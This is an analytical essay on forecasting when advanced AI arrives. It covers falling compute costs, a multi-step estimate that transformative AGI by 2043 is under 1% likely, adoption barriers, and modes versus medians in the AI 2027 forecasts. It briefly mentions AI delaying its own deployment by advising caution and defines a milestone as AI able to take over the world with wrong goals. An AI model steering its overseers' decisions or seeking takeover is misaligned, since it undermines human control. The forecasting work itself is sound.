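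The date when a capability becomes cheap may instead be easier to predict than the date when it first arrives. A developer can reach a capability early by spending far more computation on each task, which makes the first version expensive. Suppose it could arrive in 2028 at $10,000 an hour or, with a larger and better trained model, in 2031 at $100. If costs fall tenfold a year, the early version reaches $100 an hour in 2030. The two arrival dates are three years apart, but the dates when the work costs $100 an hour are only one year apart.

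It isn't clear which effect is stronger. For coding, at least, uncertainty about the first date seems to be the larger problem. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later. That shift is larger than the corrected cost-and-speed gap at either end.

### An unknown starting cost

Nobody knows what the first system with a given capability will cost to run, and Grace's post shows how much that cost can affect the wait. She took several published estimates of the computing power needed to do a human brain's work and priced them at 2015 rates. The three largest come from Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated what it would take to simulate a brain in increasing detail. The last column recalculates her waits using a modern rate of price decline.

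| Operations per second | Cost per hour in 2015 | Wait until $100 an hour, tenfold every four years | Same wait, tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 (Moravec) | $3 | None | None |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | $1,000 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 10^18 | $100,000 | 12 years | 3 years |
| 10^22 | $1 billion | 28 years | 7 years |
| 10^25 | $1 trillion | 40 years | 10 years |

By Moravec's estimate, hardware equal to a brain became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. By the largest estimate, that would not happen until 2055. Grace described the date as falling somewhere within this range of about half a century. Faster cost declines narrow the range to about a decade. Today's AI systems also make the highest starting costs look unlikely, since they do a good deal of skilled work for much less than people charge.

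Uncertainty about the starting cost also changes the shape of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the first system will probably cost ten times a person's wage, with an 80% interval from half the wage to 200 times the wage, and gives this ratio a log-normal distribution. If costs fall tenfold a year, the wait until parity, in years, is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so it has a normal distribution with negative values counted as zero. The median wait is one year, the 90th percentile is 2.3 years, and there is a 16% chance of no wait.

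Lifland's log-normal gives no probability to a wait of exactly zero, but a forecaster can add that possibility separately. With a 30% chance of no wait and a 70% chance of a wait that follows Lifland's distribution, the median falls from 6.9 months to about 3, while the mean falls proportionally less, from 21.7 months to about 15.

In this calculation, a long wait is unlikely unless it is also uncertain how fast costs will fall. A system that starts at ten times a person's wage would match that wage in one year if costs fell tenfold a year, but in about seven years if they fell only as fast as chips improve. Most of the risk of a long wait therefore comes from the chance that algorithms stop getting more efficient, and less from a high starting cost.

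### AI that makes itself cheaper

Advanced AI may shorten the wait by speeding up research on running AI more cheaply. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of answering science questions by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and that better hardware cut costs by a factor of 1.4. Together these give a factor of about 4.5 a year, so a 1,000-fold reduction would take 4.6 years. If AI tripled the speed of algorithmic progress but didn't affect hardware, the yearly factor would be 1.4 × 3.2³, or about 46, and the same reduction would take 1.8 years.

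The *AI 2027* simulation assumes a much stronger effect. It counts algorithms as half of all progress, so Lifland's 8.5-fold speed-up from a superhuman coder makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. At that speed, even the corrected 22-month gap would shrink to less than five months.

However, the system can help least when it is most expensive. With $10 million a month, a company could run only about 14 copies around the clock if each cost $1,000 an hour, compared with almost 1,400 at $10 an hour. A small group of very capable researchers might still find large savings, particularly since some of the early ones are likely to be easy. But a forecaster who assumes a big speed-up throughout the wait is also assuming that the system starts out fairly cheap.

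### Scarce chips and high prices

The formula gives the wait until the running cost falls, but the price to customers may take longer to fall. Suppose a system costs $1 an hour to run, but there are only enough chips for a million copies, and employers have ten million jobs in which a copy would be worth at least $40 an hour. The chip owners can charge about $40 an hour until they can run more copies.

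Newman expected demand to soar once capable AI became affordable, and he thought chip production would take years to catch up. He gave the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Each machine cost about $200 million and took 40 freight containers to ship. ASML had built only about 150 of them by late 2022 and was expected to make about 60 more in 2023.

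Better software eases this shortage as well as lowering the cost. If a system needs only a tenth of the computation, the same chips can run ten times as many copies, which in the example is enough for all ten million jobs. A cheaper way of making chips eases the shortage only if factories also make more of them. How far prices lag behind running costs depends on where the savings come from and on whether new uses for AI appear faster than the chips to serve them.

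## Does a low running cost bring wide deployment?

Even when running a system costs less than employing a worker, an employer still has to get access to it, trust its work, fit it into the business and stay within the law. The survey dates for full automation exclude these steps because respondents had to ignore adoption. Cheaper computing removes only some of these obstacles.

### A forecast below 1%

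In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, though he wrote in a personal capacity. They entered the essay in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

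"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines "human cost" as $25 an hour, which has to cover computation, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. This limit is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less. The paper also requires the systems to be in use on a large scale by 2043, so its forecast covers wide deployment as well as cost parity.

Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

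| Step | Chance by 2043 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Computation costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not stop progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.7% |
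| War does not cause a delay | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not cause a delay | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not cause a delay | 95% | 0.4% |

The least likely step is a large enough fall in running cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, Nvidia's newest AI chip at the time, that much computation would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They concluded that the cost had to fall about 100,000-fold, and they expected better chips to reduce it only 10- to 100-fold. The rest would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. They had no idea how much it would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten possible amounts, each ten times the last. Combining this with their forecast for chips gives a 16% chance that the cost falls far enough.

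The probabilities of the first four steps multiply to 2.3%, which is roughly the estimated chance that cheap AGI and cheap robots will exist by 2043. The other six steps reduce this to 0.4%. These estimates imply that even if both existed by then, cheap AGI would have only a 17% chance of being in wide use, although a war or a depression could also delay the invention itself.

### Enough chips and power

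The world's 5 billion workers work about 10 trillion hours a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that doing a tenth of that work would take about 250 million AI workers running at once, each busy half of the time.

Suppose one AI worker needs 10^16 operations per second. An H100 chip delivers about a tenth of that in practice, so each AI worker would need ten chips and cost $25 an hour to run. Doing a tenth of the world's work would then take 2.5 billion chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use 5,000 gigawatts, about ten times what the United States generates.

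Now suppose there are only 10 million chips, enough for a million AI workers at once, and that some employers would pay more for one than others:

| Value of an AI worker to the employer | Jobs worth at least that much |
|---|---|
| $100 an hour | 1 million |
| $50 an hour | 10 million |
| $25 an hour | 50 million |

The million AI workers go to the highest bidders, at about $100 an hour, or four times the running cost. If better software then cuts the computation to a tenth, the running cost falls to $2.50 and the same chips can run 10 million AI workers. But the price falls only to about $50, because the ten-millionth employer will still pay that much. The running cost has fallen tenfold while the price has only halved. (These running costs count each chip at $2.50 an hour. In a shortage, chip owners could charge far more, so a developer that rents its chips might keep little of the difference.)

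High prices give companies a reason to build more, but building takes time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow three to five years for a new chip factory, about four for a coal or gas power station and about ten for a nuclear one. They cite the chip shortage that began in 2020. It cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 alone, yet chipmakers took around three years to catch up with demand.

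Robots could be just as scarce. If AI did a tenth of the world's work and four fifths of those jobs required a robot body, about 40 million robots would wear out each year. By comparison, Tesla took 13 years from launching its first car to making a million cars in one year.

### Is it fair to multiply ten steps?

Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps almost always gives a low number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. The result is too low if success at one step makes success at the next more likely and the forecaster ignores this.

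For example, suppose AI research is equally likely to go well or badly, and each of four steps has a 90% chance of success if it goes well and a 30% chance if it goes badly. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the four together gives 13%. The true chance that all four succeed is 33%, because nearly all the cases where they do are ones where research goes well. A forecaster can get this answer by multiplying 60% for the first step by 75%, 84% and 88% for the rest, since each success is evidence that research is going well.

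Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did adjust their probabilities this way. They assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories and power stations much faster than today's does. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, because rival countries and worried citizens would react to AGI.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can also give too low an estimate if the chain leaves out alternative routes. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" argues that its steps are general enough to cover almost any route, and that its only strong technical assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary transistors. It also applies the method to the year 2100 and gets 41%, to show that the method can produce high numbers.

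Their defence of the method is reasonable, but the result still depends on when they think AGI would arrive. They assume that if it comes before 2043, it will probably come in the final five years of that period. That leaves little time to build factories and robots, and many years in which a war or a pandemic could interfere. If AGI arrived in 2030, nearly all the later steps would become more likely. They accept that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimates of the risks of delay. Removing all five of those risks raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 1.1%.

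The second step also looks easier to bypass than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume. It is based on the 20 to 30 years people need to learn complex jobs by practice. But an AI needs to learn a job only once, after which its developer can copy it, and many copies can practise in parallel and share what they learn. They mention parallel practice but still give the step only a 40% chance. If a forecaster drops this step and the five risks of delay, and raises the cost step to 80%, the total probability becomes 13%.

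### What later data contradict

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders greatly underestimated how fast the AI chip industry could grow. In early 2023, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $16 billion a year and had been growing about 50% annually. They considered it aggressive to assume that this growth would continue. At that rate, revenue would have reached about $65 billion a year by mid-2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026) reports data-centre revenue of $89 billion in a single quarter, equivalent to $356 billion a year. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices, so the number of chips has probably grown less than revenue.

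They also doubted that one company could raise $100 billion for a speculative AI project. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion between them on data centres and other capital projects in 2026.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumptions about computation also look too pessimistic. Ord estimates that GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on software tasks that take people 45 minutes, or $26 if half the attempts fail. At $2.50 an hour per H100 chip, $26 an hour pays for about ten chips, or 10^16 operations per second. That is the smallest of the ten amounts the pair considered, and they gave it a 10% chance. AI that can do every job may need much more, but the evidence from software favours the low end of their range. They also did not use the trend in algorithmic improvements, which have recently cut the cost of reaching a given test score about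 threefold a year.

Their forecast for the chips themselves has held up better. They expected the computation a dollar buys to grow 10-fold to 100-fold by 2043. At the more recent growth rate, a factor of 1.4 a year, it would grow about 150-fold in 15 years, slightly above their range.

### The cost of fitting AI to a workplace

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that the US regulator had approved about 200 algorithms for radiology, but that the world was short of radiologists. They quote Kevin Fischer, who built a radiology AI company and explained that hospitals lock up their data and all work differently, and that radiologists spend much of their time discussing findings with other doctors.

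Poor reliability can also limit the deployment of a system that works most of the time. One of the two authors regularly rode in driverless taxis in 2023, but they saw no effect on taxi drivers' jobs. The driverless taxi companies were still struggling with rare situations on the road. A low hourly price doesn't solve this problem, because the cost of a successful task includes the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work.

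In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how much work is worth automating once set-up costs are included. They studied computer vision, AI that interprets images, because its costs are easier to model than those of chatbots. They picked 420 tasks from a US government database of occupations that depend on looking at something, such as checking products for damage. They asked people who knew the tasks how accurate the work must be, then estimated the cost of an AI system that accurate. The estimate covered engineering, data, training, regular retraining and five years of use, and assumed that computing gets 22% cheaper each year.

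In one model, only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks are for work that firms would find worth automating. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* compares this with the 80% of vision tasks that are technically feasible to automate, and attributes the difference to the cost of customising AI for each business.

Set-up costs can make a system too expensive for a small business even if it costs nothing to run. Svanberg and colleagues imagine a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, which is less than it would cost. If the system cost $700,000 to develop, lasted five years and cost nothing to run, it would save the bakery only about $70,000 in that time, so ten bakeries would have to share it for the savings to cover the development cost.

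The 23% estimate applies if each firm pays for its own specially trained system. A general model that can already recognise spoiled food needs much less preparation, so the share worth automating is probably higher now.

### Automating part of a task

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let a firm automate part of a task instead of all or none of it. The firm chooses how accurate its AI should be, and tries to minimise

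total cost = (1 − δr) × labour cost without AI + AI cost

Here δ (delta) is the share of the work that depends on vision, and r is the share of that visual work the AI takes over. A more accurate AI takes over more of the work, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

Suppose a task costs $100,000 a year in wages and 80% of the work is visual. In the last column, a firm ten times as large uses the same AI at the same cost, because the entire cost is for development.

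| Visual work done by AI | AI cost | Remaining wages | Total | Total for the larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 | $615,000 |
| 75% | $25,000 | $40,000 | $65,000 | $425,000 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $260,000 |

The smaller firm does best by automating three quarters of the visual work. Full automation would be cheaper than using only people, but automating the last quarter would cost more than it saves. The larger firm does best by automating all of it.

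Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work. They assumed that people need less time when AI leaves them less uncertain, as when it narrows a scan down to a few possible diagnoses. If each firm develops its own AI, about 11% of the pay for these tasks is worth automating, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. The share rises sharply if a single provider can serve every firm. (The 11% and the earlier 23% come from different models, so they don't show a decline.)

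Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their conclusion depends on AI remaining expensive at high accuracy. If every AI cost in the table fell by 90%, full automation would cost the smaller firm $26,000, compared with $42,500 for automating three quarters. Better chips and algorithms could cut computing costs quickly, but the cost of having experts label training data may fall much more slowly.

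### Adoption in 2026

The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. At half a percentage point a month, the share would reach 50% in early 2031, though adoption may not continue at a steady pace.

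Large companies are further along in deploying AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Spending on set-up could be delaying the benefits, or the agents may not be saving much yet.

These surveys measure how many firms use AI, not how much work it does. A firm can count as a user if it uses AI for one minor task, and the total does not change if that firm later gives AI much more work.

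### AI that can install itself

People still have to set up most of the systems in these surveys. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to spread slowly too, because companies will need years to learn what it does well, how closely to supervise it and how to retrain their staff. They point out that the case for remote work was about as good in 2019 as in 2023, but companies reconsidered their habits only when a pandemic forced them to. Factories were also slow to benefit from electricity. They first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and only later redesigned production to make the most of them.

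Unlike an electric motor, which can't redesign a factory, AI that can do nearly all skilled work could also connect itself to a firm's records, test itself on past cases and train the staff. If the bakery's $700,000 system takes 5,000 hours of specialist work at $140 an hour, AI that could do the same work for $5 an hour would cut the cost to $25,000. A single bakery would save $70,000 over five years, so it could afford its own system.

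A low running cost would therefore also reduce set-up costs, at least where setting up means programming and planning. It would help much less with obstacles outside the firm's control. Hospitals could still refuse to share their data, and someone would still have to manufacture the cameras and robots. Governments could also restrict AI that works well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that governments have done this with human cloning.

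The slow rise in the Census figures is therefore weak evidence about how quickly firms would adopt AI that could set itself up. New companies might build their whole business around such AI and avoid the old habits. They would still have to compete for the same chips, and some uses would still need physical equipment, such as the camera for the bakery's AI.

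## How should the most likely year, the median and the spread be read?

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, and many people took that year as the authors' forecast. It was close to the most likely year in their distributions, but they thought the coder would probably arrive later. The table shows this difference in the simulations that Lifland and Jurkovic published, using Lifland's inputs.

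| Method | Most likely year | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizon, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmark and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmark and gaps, May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

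When Lifland revised the gaps method in May, the median of its forecast moved 15 months, but the mode, or most likely year, hardly moved. Anyone following only the mode would have missed most of the change.

### Why the story stayed in 2027

The year was originally Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which had been 2027 since late 2022. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mainly because he found the argument behind the gaps method convincing.

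The team kept the story set in 2027 to avoid rewriting it, and Kokotajlo later said that moving it by a year would hardly have changed its implications. He said they would have moved it if their modelling had made 2027 look implausible. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, says that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year.

Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. He accepted the earlier date because Kokotajlo led the project and the story was meant to express Kokotajlo's view. Lifland now thinks it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the two.

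### Is the most likely year misleading?

One critic found the title very odd because the published medians for the superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. He argued that if the forecasters were right, their warning would lose credibility just before people needed it.

Lifland replied that neither the forecasters with the 2033 median nor Jurkovic, whose median was 2028, had written the scenario. Everyone who did write it had a most likely year of about 2027 and gave the superhuman coder at least a 20% chance of arriving by then. Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%. Lifland thought it unclear whether a median makes a better date for a story than a mode, though he sympathised with the worry about credibility.

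Lifland has since said that using the mode is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about the choice. In a log-normal distribution, the mode falls below the 15th percentile once σ exceeds about 1.04, so a story set in the modal year would then fail his test. The year 2027 falls within the percentile range for all the authors.

It is harder to say whether *AI 2027* disclosed the later medians clearly enough. The scenario mentioned Kokotajlo's in its first footnote, and the timelines forecast listed the others, but far more people saw the title than the footnote. Ord observes that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

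Other people disagreed about what caution requires. One reader wanted a date between 2028 and 2030, so that the story would stay relevant longer and the public would be less likely to dismiss its authors as always wrong. Another answered that it can be just as prudent to warn people about a danger that might come early, even if it probably won't.

Setting the story in the most likely year seems reasonable. A detailed story is almost certain to get details wrong whatever year it is set in, and the authors took 2027 seriously as a possible date. The title is harder to defend, because people who never read the rest would see only one year. Printing the median next to the title would have mostly answered this objection.

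### Choosing the likeliest next step

A scenario written one step at a time can also give the wrong date if its author always chooses the most likely next step. Suppose six steps remain before a milestone, and each has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking eight, independently of the others. If the author always chooses the more likely duration, the scenario reaches the milestone in 12 months.

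| Slow steps | Total time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 5% |
| 1 | 18 months | 19% |
| 2 | 24 months | 31% |
| 3 | 30 months | 28% |
| 4 or more | 36 to 48 months | 18% |

The most likely total and the median are both 24 months, twice as long as in the story. A 12-month total requires all six steps to go quickly, which is unlikely even though each step on its own is likely to. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2027* compared this with planning a project. The steps might add up to four months on paper, but a realistic estimate is six because something usually goes wrong.

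The bias shrinks if the steps tend to be fast or slow together. If all six always took the same time as each other, the 12-month story would have a 60% chance of being right.

A story built from the most likely event at each step can also leave out something that will probably happen, depending on how the steps are defined. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a story written month by month would never include it, although it has an 84% chance of happening within three years. Lifland raised this problem when a reader asked how the team had used the word "mode". He meant only the most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive. For the plot, the team combined likely next steps with a judgement about whether the whole course of events looked plausible.

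The scenario's starting date came from Kokotajlo's overall forecast, so this bias does not explain it. The bias could still have affected the pace of later events.

### When newspapers compared a mode with a median

In late 2025 and early 2026, the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. They measured the delay by comparing 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with a date from the new model. The AI Futures Project objected to this method in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026.

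The model produced the new date with every input set to its median, and this result can differ from the median of the full simulation. The articles presented the date as Kokotajlo's view, but it came from Lifland's inputs, which the model's website showed by default. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new modes very prominently.

It then published both men's past forecasts of the median date for AGI, going back to 2018. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026.

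| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

(Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough guesses from the probabilities he gave for 2040.)

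Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later. Measuring from the scenario's 2027 instead of his earlier median would make the shift look like three and a half years, and also mistaking Lifland's new median for Kokotajlo's would make it look like seven and a half. A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic at both dates.

The project wrote to each of the publications. According to a comment under a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one replied, and it denied any error. By April, part of the delay had disappeared.

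### Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026

Ord's essay on broad timelines describes the distribution Kokotajlo held before the April change for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Kokotajlo thinks the milestone will probably come after the most likely year, which is the peak and most visible feature of his curve. Ord thinks the median isn't much better as a summary. If Kokotajlo gave only his median, "four years", almost everyone would take him to mean roughly three to five. But he gives a 10% chance that the milestone comes within the next year and another 10% that it takes more than 25 years.

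It is tempting to rebuild the whole curve from a couple of these numbers by assuming that it is log-normal. Each pair of numbers gives a different answer, however:

| What the forecast contains | σ it implies |
|---|---|
| A 27% chance of arrival by the mode | 0.6 |
| A median of 4 years and a 10th percentile of 1 year | 1.1 |
| A median of 4 years and a 90th percentile of at least 25 years | 1.4 or more |

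A log-normal with a median of four years and σ = 0.6 has an 80% interval from about 1.9 to 8.6 years. The chance of a wait longer than 25 years is then roughly 0.1%, about a hundredth of Kokotajlo's estimate.

These values of σ are approximate because the dates are whole years. The 27% seems to include all of 2028, while the peak could be anywhere in that year. The median was, more precisely, December 2030, nearly five years after the January forecast. His chances for each presidential term are a better check because they don't depend on where the peak is. Together with the exact median, they imply a σ of about 0.8 for arrival by January 2029, 1.1 for January 2033 and January 2037, and at least 1.3 for the end of 2050. A true log-normal would give the same σ at every date. His curve is fairly narrow for near dates and much wider for later ones, as it would be if he were combining a world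 where present methods are enough with one where they aren't.

Unlike the median, the "most likely" date also depends on the periods a forecaster compares. Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028, falls in the current presidential term, but he gives that term 28% and the next one 35%. The current term had only three years left, so its years were still slightly more likely on average than those of the next term.

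Three numbers describe this distribution better than one. Its 25th percentile is in late 2028, its median is December 2030, and its 75th percentile is in late 2036. One reader of Ord's essay suggested publishing forecasts in this form, since American universities already report applicants' test scores that way. Another reader doubted that most of his friends would understand even these three numbers. Ord suggested telling them instead that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

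### "This decade or bust"

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called AGI timelines "very lognormal" and summed them up as "this decade or bust". He meant that AGI could still arrive after this decade but with a lower chance each year, which gives the distribution its long tail.

The computation used to train the leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year. He argues that it can't keep growing that fast beyond this decade because there won't be enough chips, electricity or money. After 2030, most progress would have to come from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easier improvements. He concludes that the yearly chance of AGI will then drop sharply.

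Patel argues that the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before then, will fall. A falling curve alone doesn't establish this. If the hazard rate stayed at 10%, the probability assigned to each successive year would still fall, because AGI would be increasingly likely to have arrived already.

A simple calculation shows how large the drop might be. Fourfold yearly growth in computing is two doublings a year. Suppose better algorithms add the equivalent of another 1.5, and each doubling is equally likely to produce AGI. If growth in computing slows to half a doubling a year, the total falls from 3.5 doublings to 2, and the yearly chance of AGI falls by about 40%. If algorithmic progress also slows to half a doubling a year, the total falls to 1 and the chance falls by about 70%. The sharp drop depends on this second slowdown, which is less certain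 than the first. AI that helps with research could counteract it.

Patel's own dates limit how literally the slogan can be taken. He would bet at even odds that by 2032 AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person does, so he thinks this is at least as likely to happen after this decade as during it. The table shows log-normal curves that start in June 2025, when he wrote, and have a median in mid-2032.

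| σ | By the end of 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| 1 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| 2 | 45% | 20% | 35% |

Only the widest curve looks anything like "this decade or bust". Patel describes his distributions as "super wide", but a log-normal with σ = 2 and this median peaks about seven weeks after the forecast, which he can't have meant. With σ = 1, the hazard rate falls slowly, from 12% a year at the end of 2029 to 9% ten years later.

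His reasoning is plausible, but it fits a curve with a break in it better than a log-normal. If the chance is 11% a year until the end of 2030 and 3% a year after that, the median is still mid-2032. This decade gets 48% of the probability, the next ten years get only 14%, and the rest comes later.

Kokotajlo's forecast has a milder version of the same pattern. The yearly chance falls from about 15% in the next presidential term to at most 6% from 2037 to 2050.

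The critic who objected to the title of *AI 2027* thought that investors would suddenly stop funding the growth in research if it hadn't made a profit. If AGI needed one more year of growth than they would fund, it could slip into the mid-2030s. Lifland thought such a sudden stop was unlikely. He argued that if AGI were close in 2027, AI companies would be earning more and investors would keep paying, even if growth slowed somewhat.

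### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than join the "short" or "long" camp in the debate over timelines. One reason is that well-informed people disagree a great deal, and someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all of those who disagree with her are wrong. The other is that the experts themselves, including those with a reputation for short timelines, have wide distributions.

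Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. His distribution is stretched on the late side even on a logarithmic scale, as Kokotajlo's is.

One commenter thought this milestone was too vague because people could argue for years about whether an AI is able to take over. Ord answered that an exact milestone can be less useful for planning. For example, a forecast of when AI could replace 99% of remote workers depends heavily on the last few jobs, which people might keep for legal or personal reasons that hardly affect the danger.

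He concludes from the spread that officials shouldn't pick whichever credible date suits them or wait for the uncertainty to shrink, because it probably won't until it is too late to prepare. They should insure against an early arrival. But people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding an organisation or training students. Plans for 2035 should also allow for changes in government, leading companies and technology.

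Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have much effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's January forecast, which uses a somewhat different milestone, it would keep only about half. Even then, the book might still be its author's best project if the next-best option is less than half as valuable.

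### Do early dates deserve extra weight?

In a reply to Ord, one writer accepted the broad distribution but argued that most people should still concentrate on early dates. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He expected work aimed at an early arrival to achieve more because fewer people are doing it, the world will be more familiar then, and an early arrival is more dangerous. He also thought this work would usually still be useful if AI came later, while work designed for a late arrival would be less useful if AI came soon.

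Comparing the options means multiplying probabilities by values. With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, a project that helps only in that case must do more than four times as much good as one that helps only later. With a 50% chance, it only has to do more good than the other. Two people could agree completely on how valuable early preparation is and still choose different work because their forecasts differ. (If the first few people on a problem achieve the most, a community should also divide its effort and not put everything into the better option.)

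As a tentative exception, the reply suggested that work to make a good future better, rather than to prevent a disaster, may have more effect if AI arrives late.

Another commenter thought Ord had overestimated how well people were already preparing for an early arrival. He argued that many researchers working on problems other than controlling AI assume, without saying so, that they will have time to finish. If AI arrives soon, slowing its development may be the only thing that helps with those problems. This seems a fair criticism of how people divide their effort, and it is compatible with a broad forecast.

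Someone who thinks early dates matter three times as much as later ones should prepare for them more, but shouldn't report an earlier median for that reason. Ord suspects that people confuse importance with probability, with one side talking about the next few years because they matter most and the other about later years because they are more likely.

### Spread within a forecast and disagreement between forecasters

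A wide range of published dates can mean that each forecaster is uncertain, that the forecasters disagree, or both. Ord shows forecasts from 2023 by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, for when AI could replace 99% of remote workers. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

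If forecasts are log-normal and carry equal weight, the two kinds of uncertainty combine simply. The square of the combined σ equals the average of the squares of the individual σ values plus the variance of the forecasters' medians, measured on the logarithmic scale. Take three people with medians of 4, 8 and 20 years:

| σ of each forecast | σ of the combined forecast | Share of the variance due to disagreement |
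|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 83% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 30% |

In the first row, each person is confident, so most of the uncertainty is about whom to believe. In the second, a fivefold difference between the earliest and latest medians adds only about 20% to σ, because each person is already very uncertain. Most AI forecasts resemble the second row, so the wide distributions of individual experts, which Ord points out, are probably a stronger reason for a broad forecast than the disagreement between experts.

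Two forecasters can have similar medians while each remains very uncertain. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians shrank from 31 years in 2021 to about four in January 2026. Their 80% intervals for AI far beyond human ability still spanned more than a century, from 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and from 2028 to 2165 for Lifland.

A forecaster's own view can also be unstable. Responding to the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his numbers more closely and found he was close to Lifland. He said his views weren't very stable. A change of a few months in one person's median may therefore mean little.

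### Judging a forecast after its most likely year

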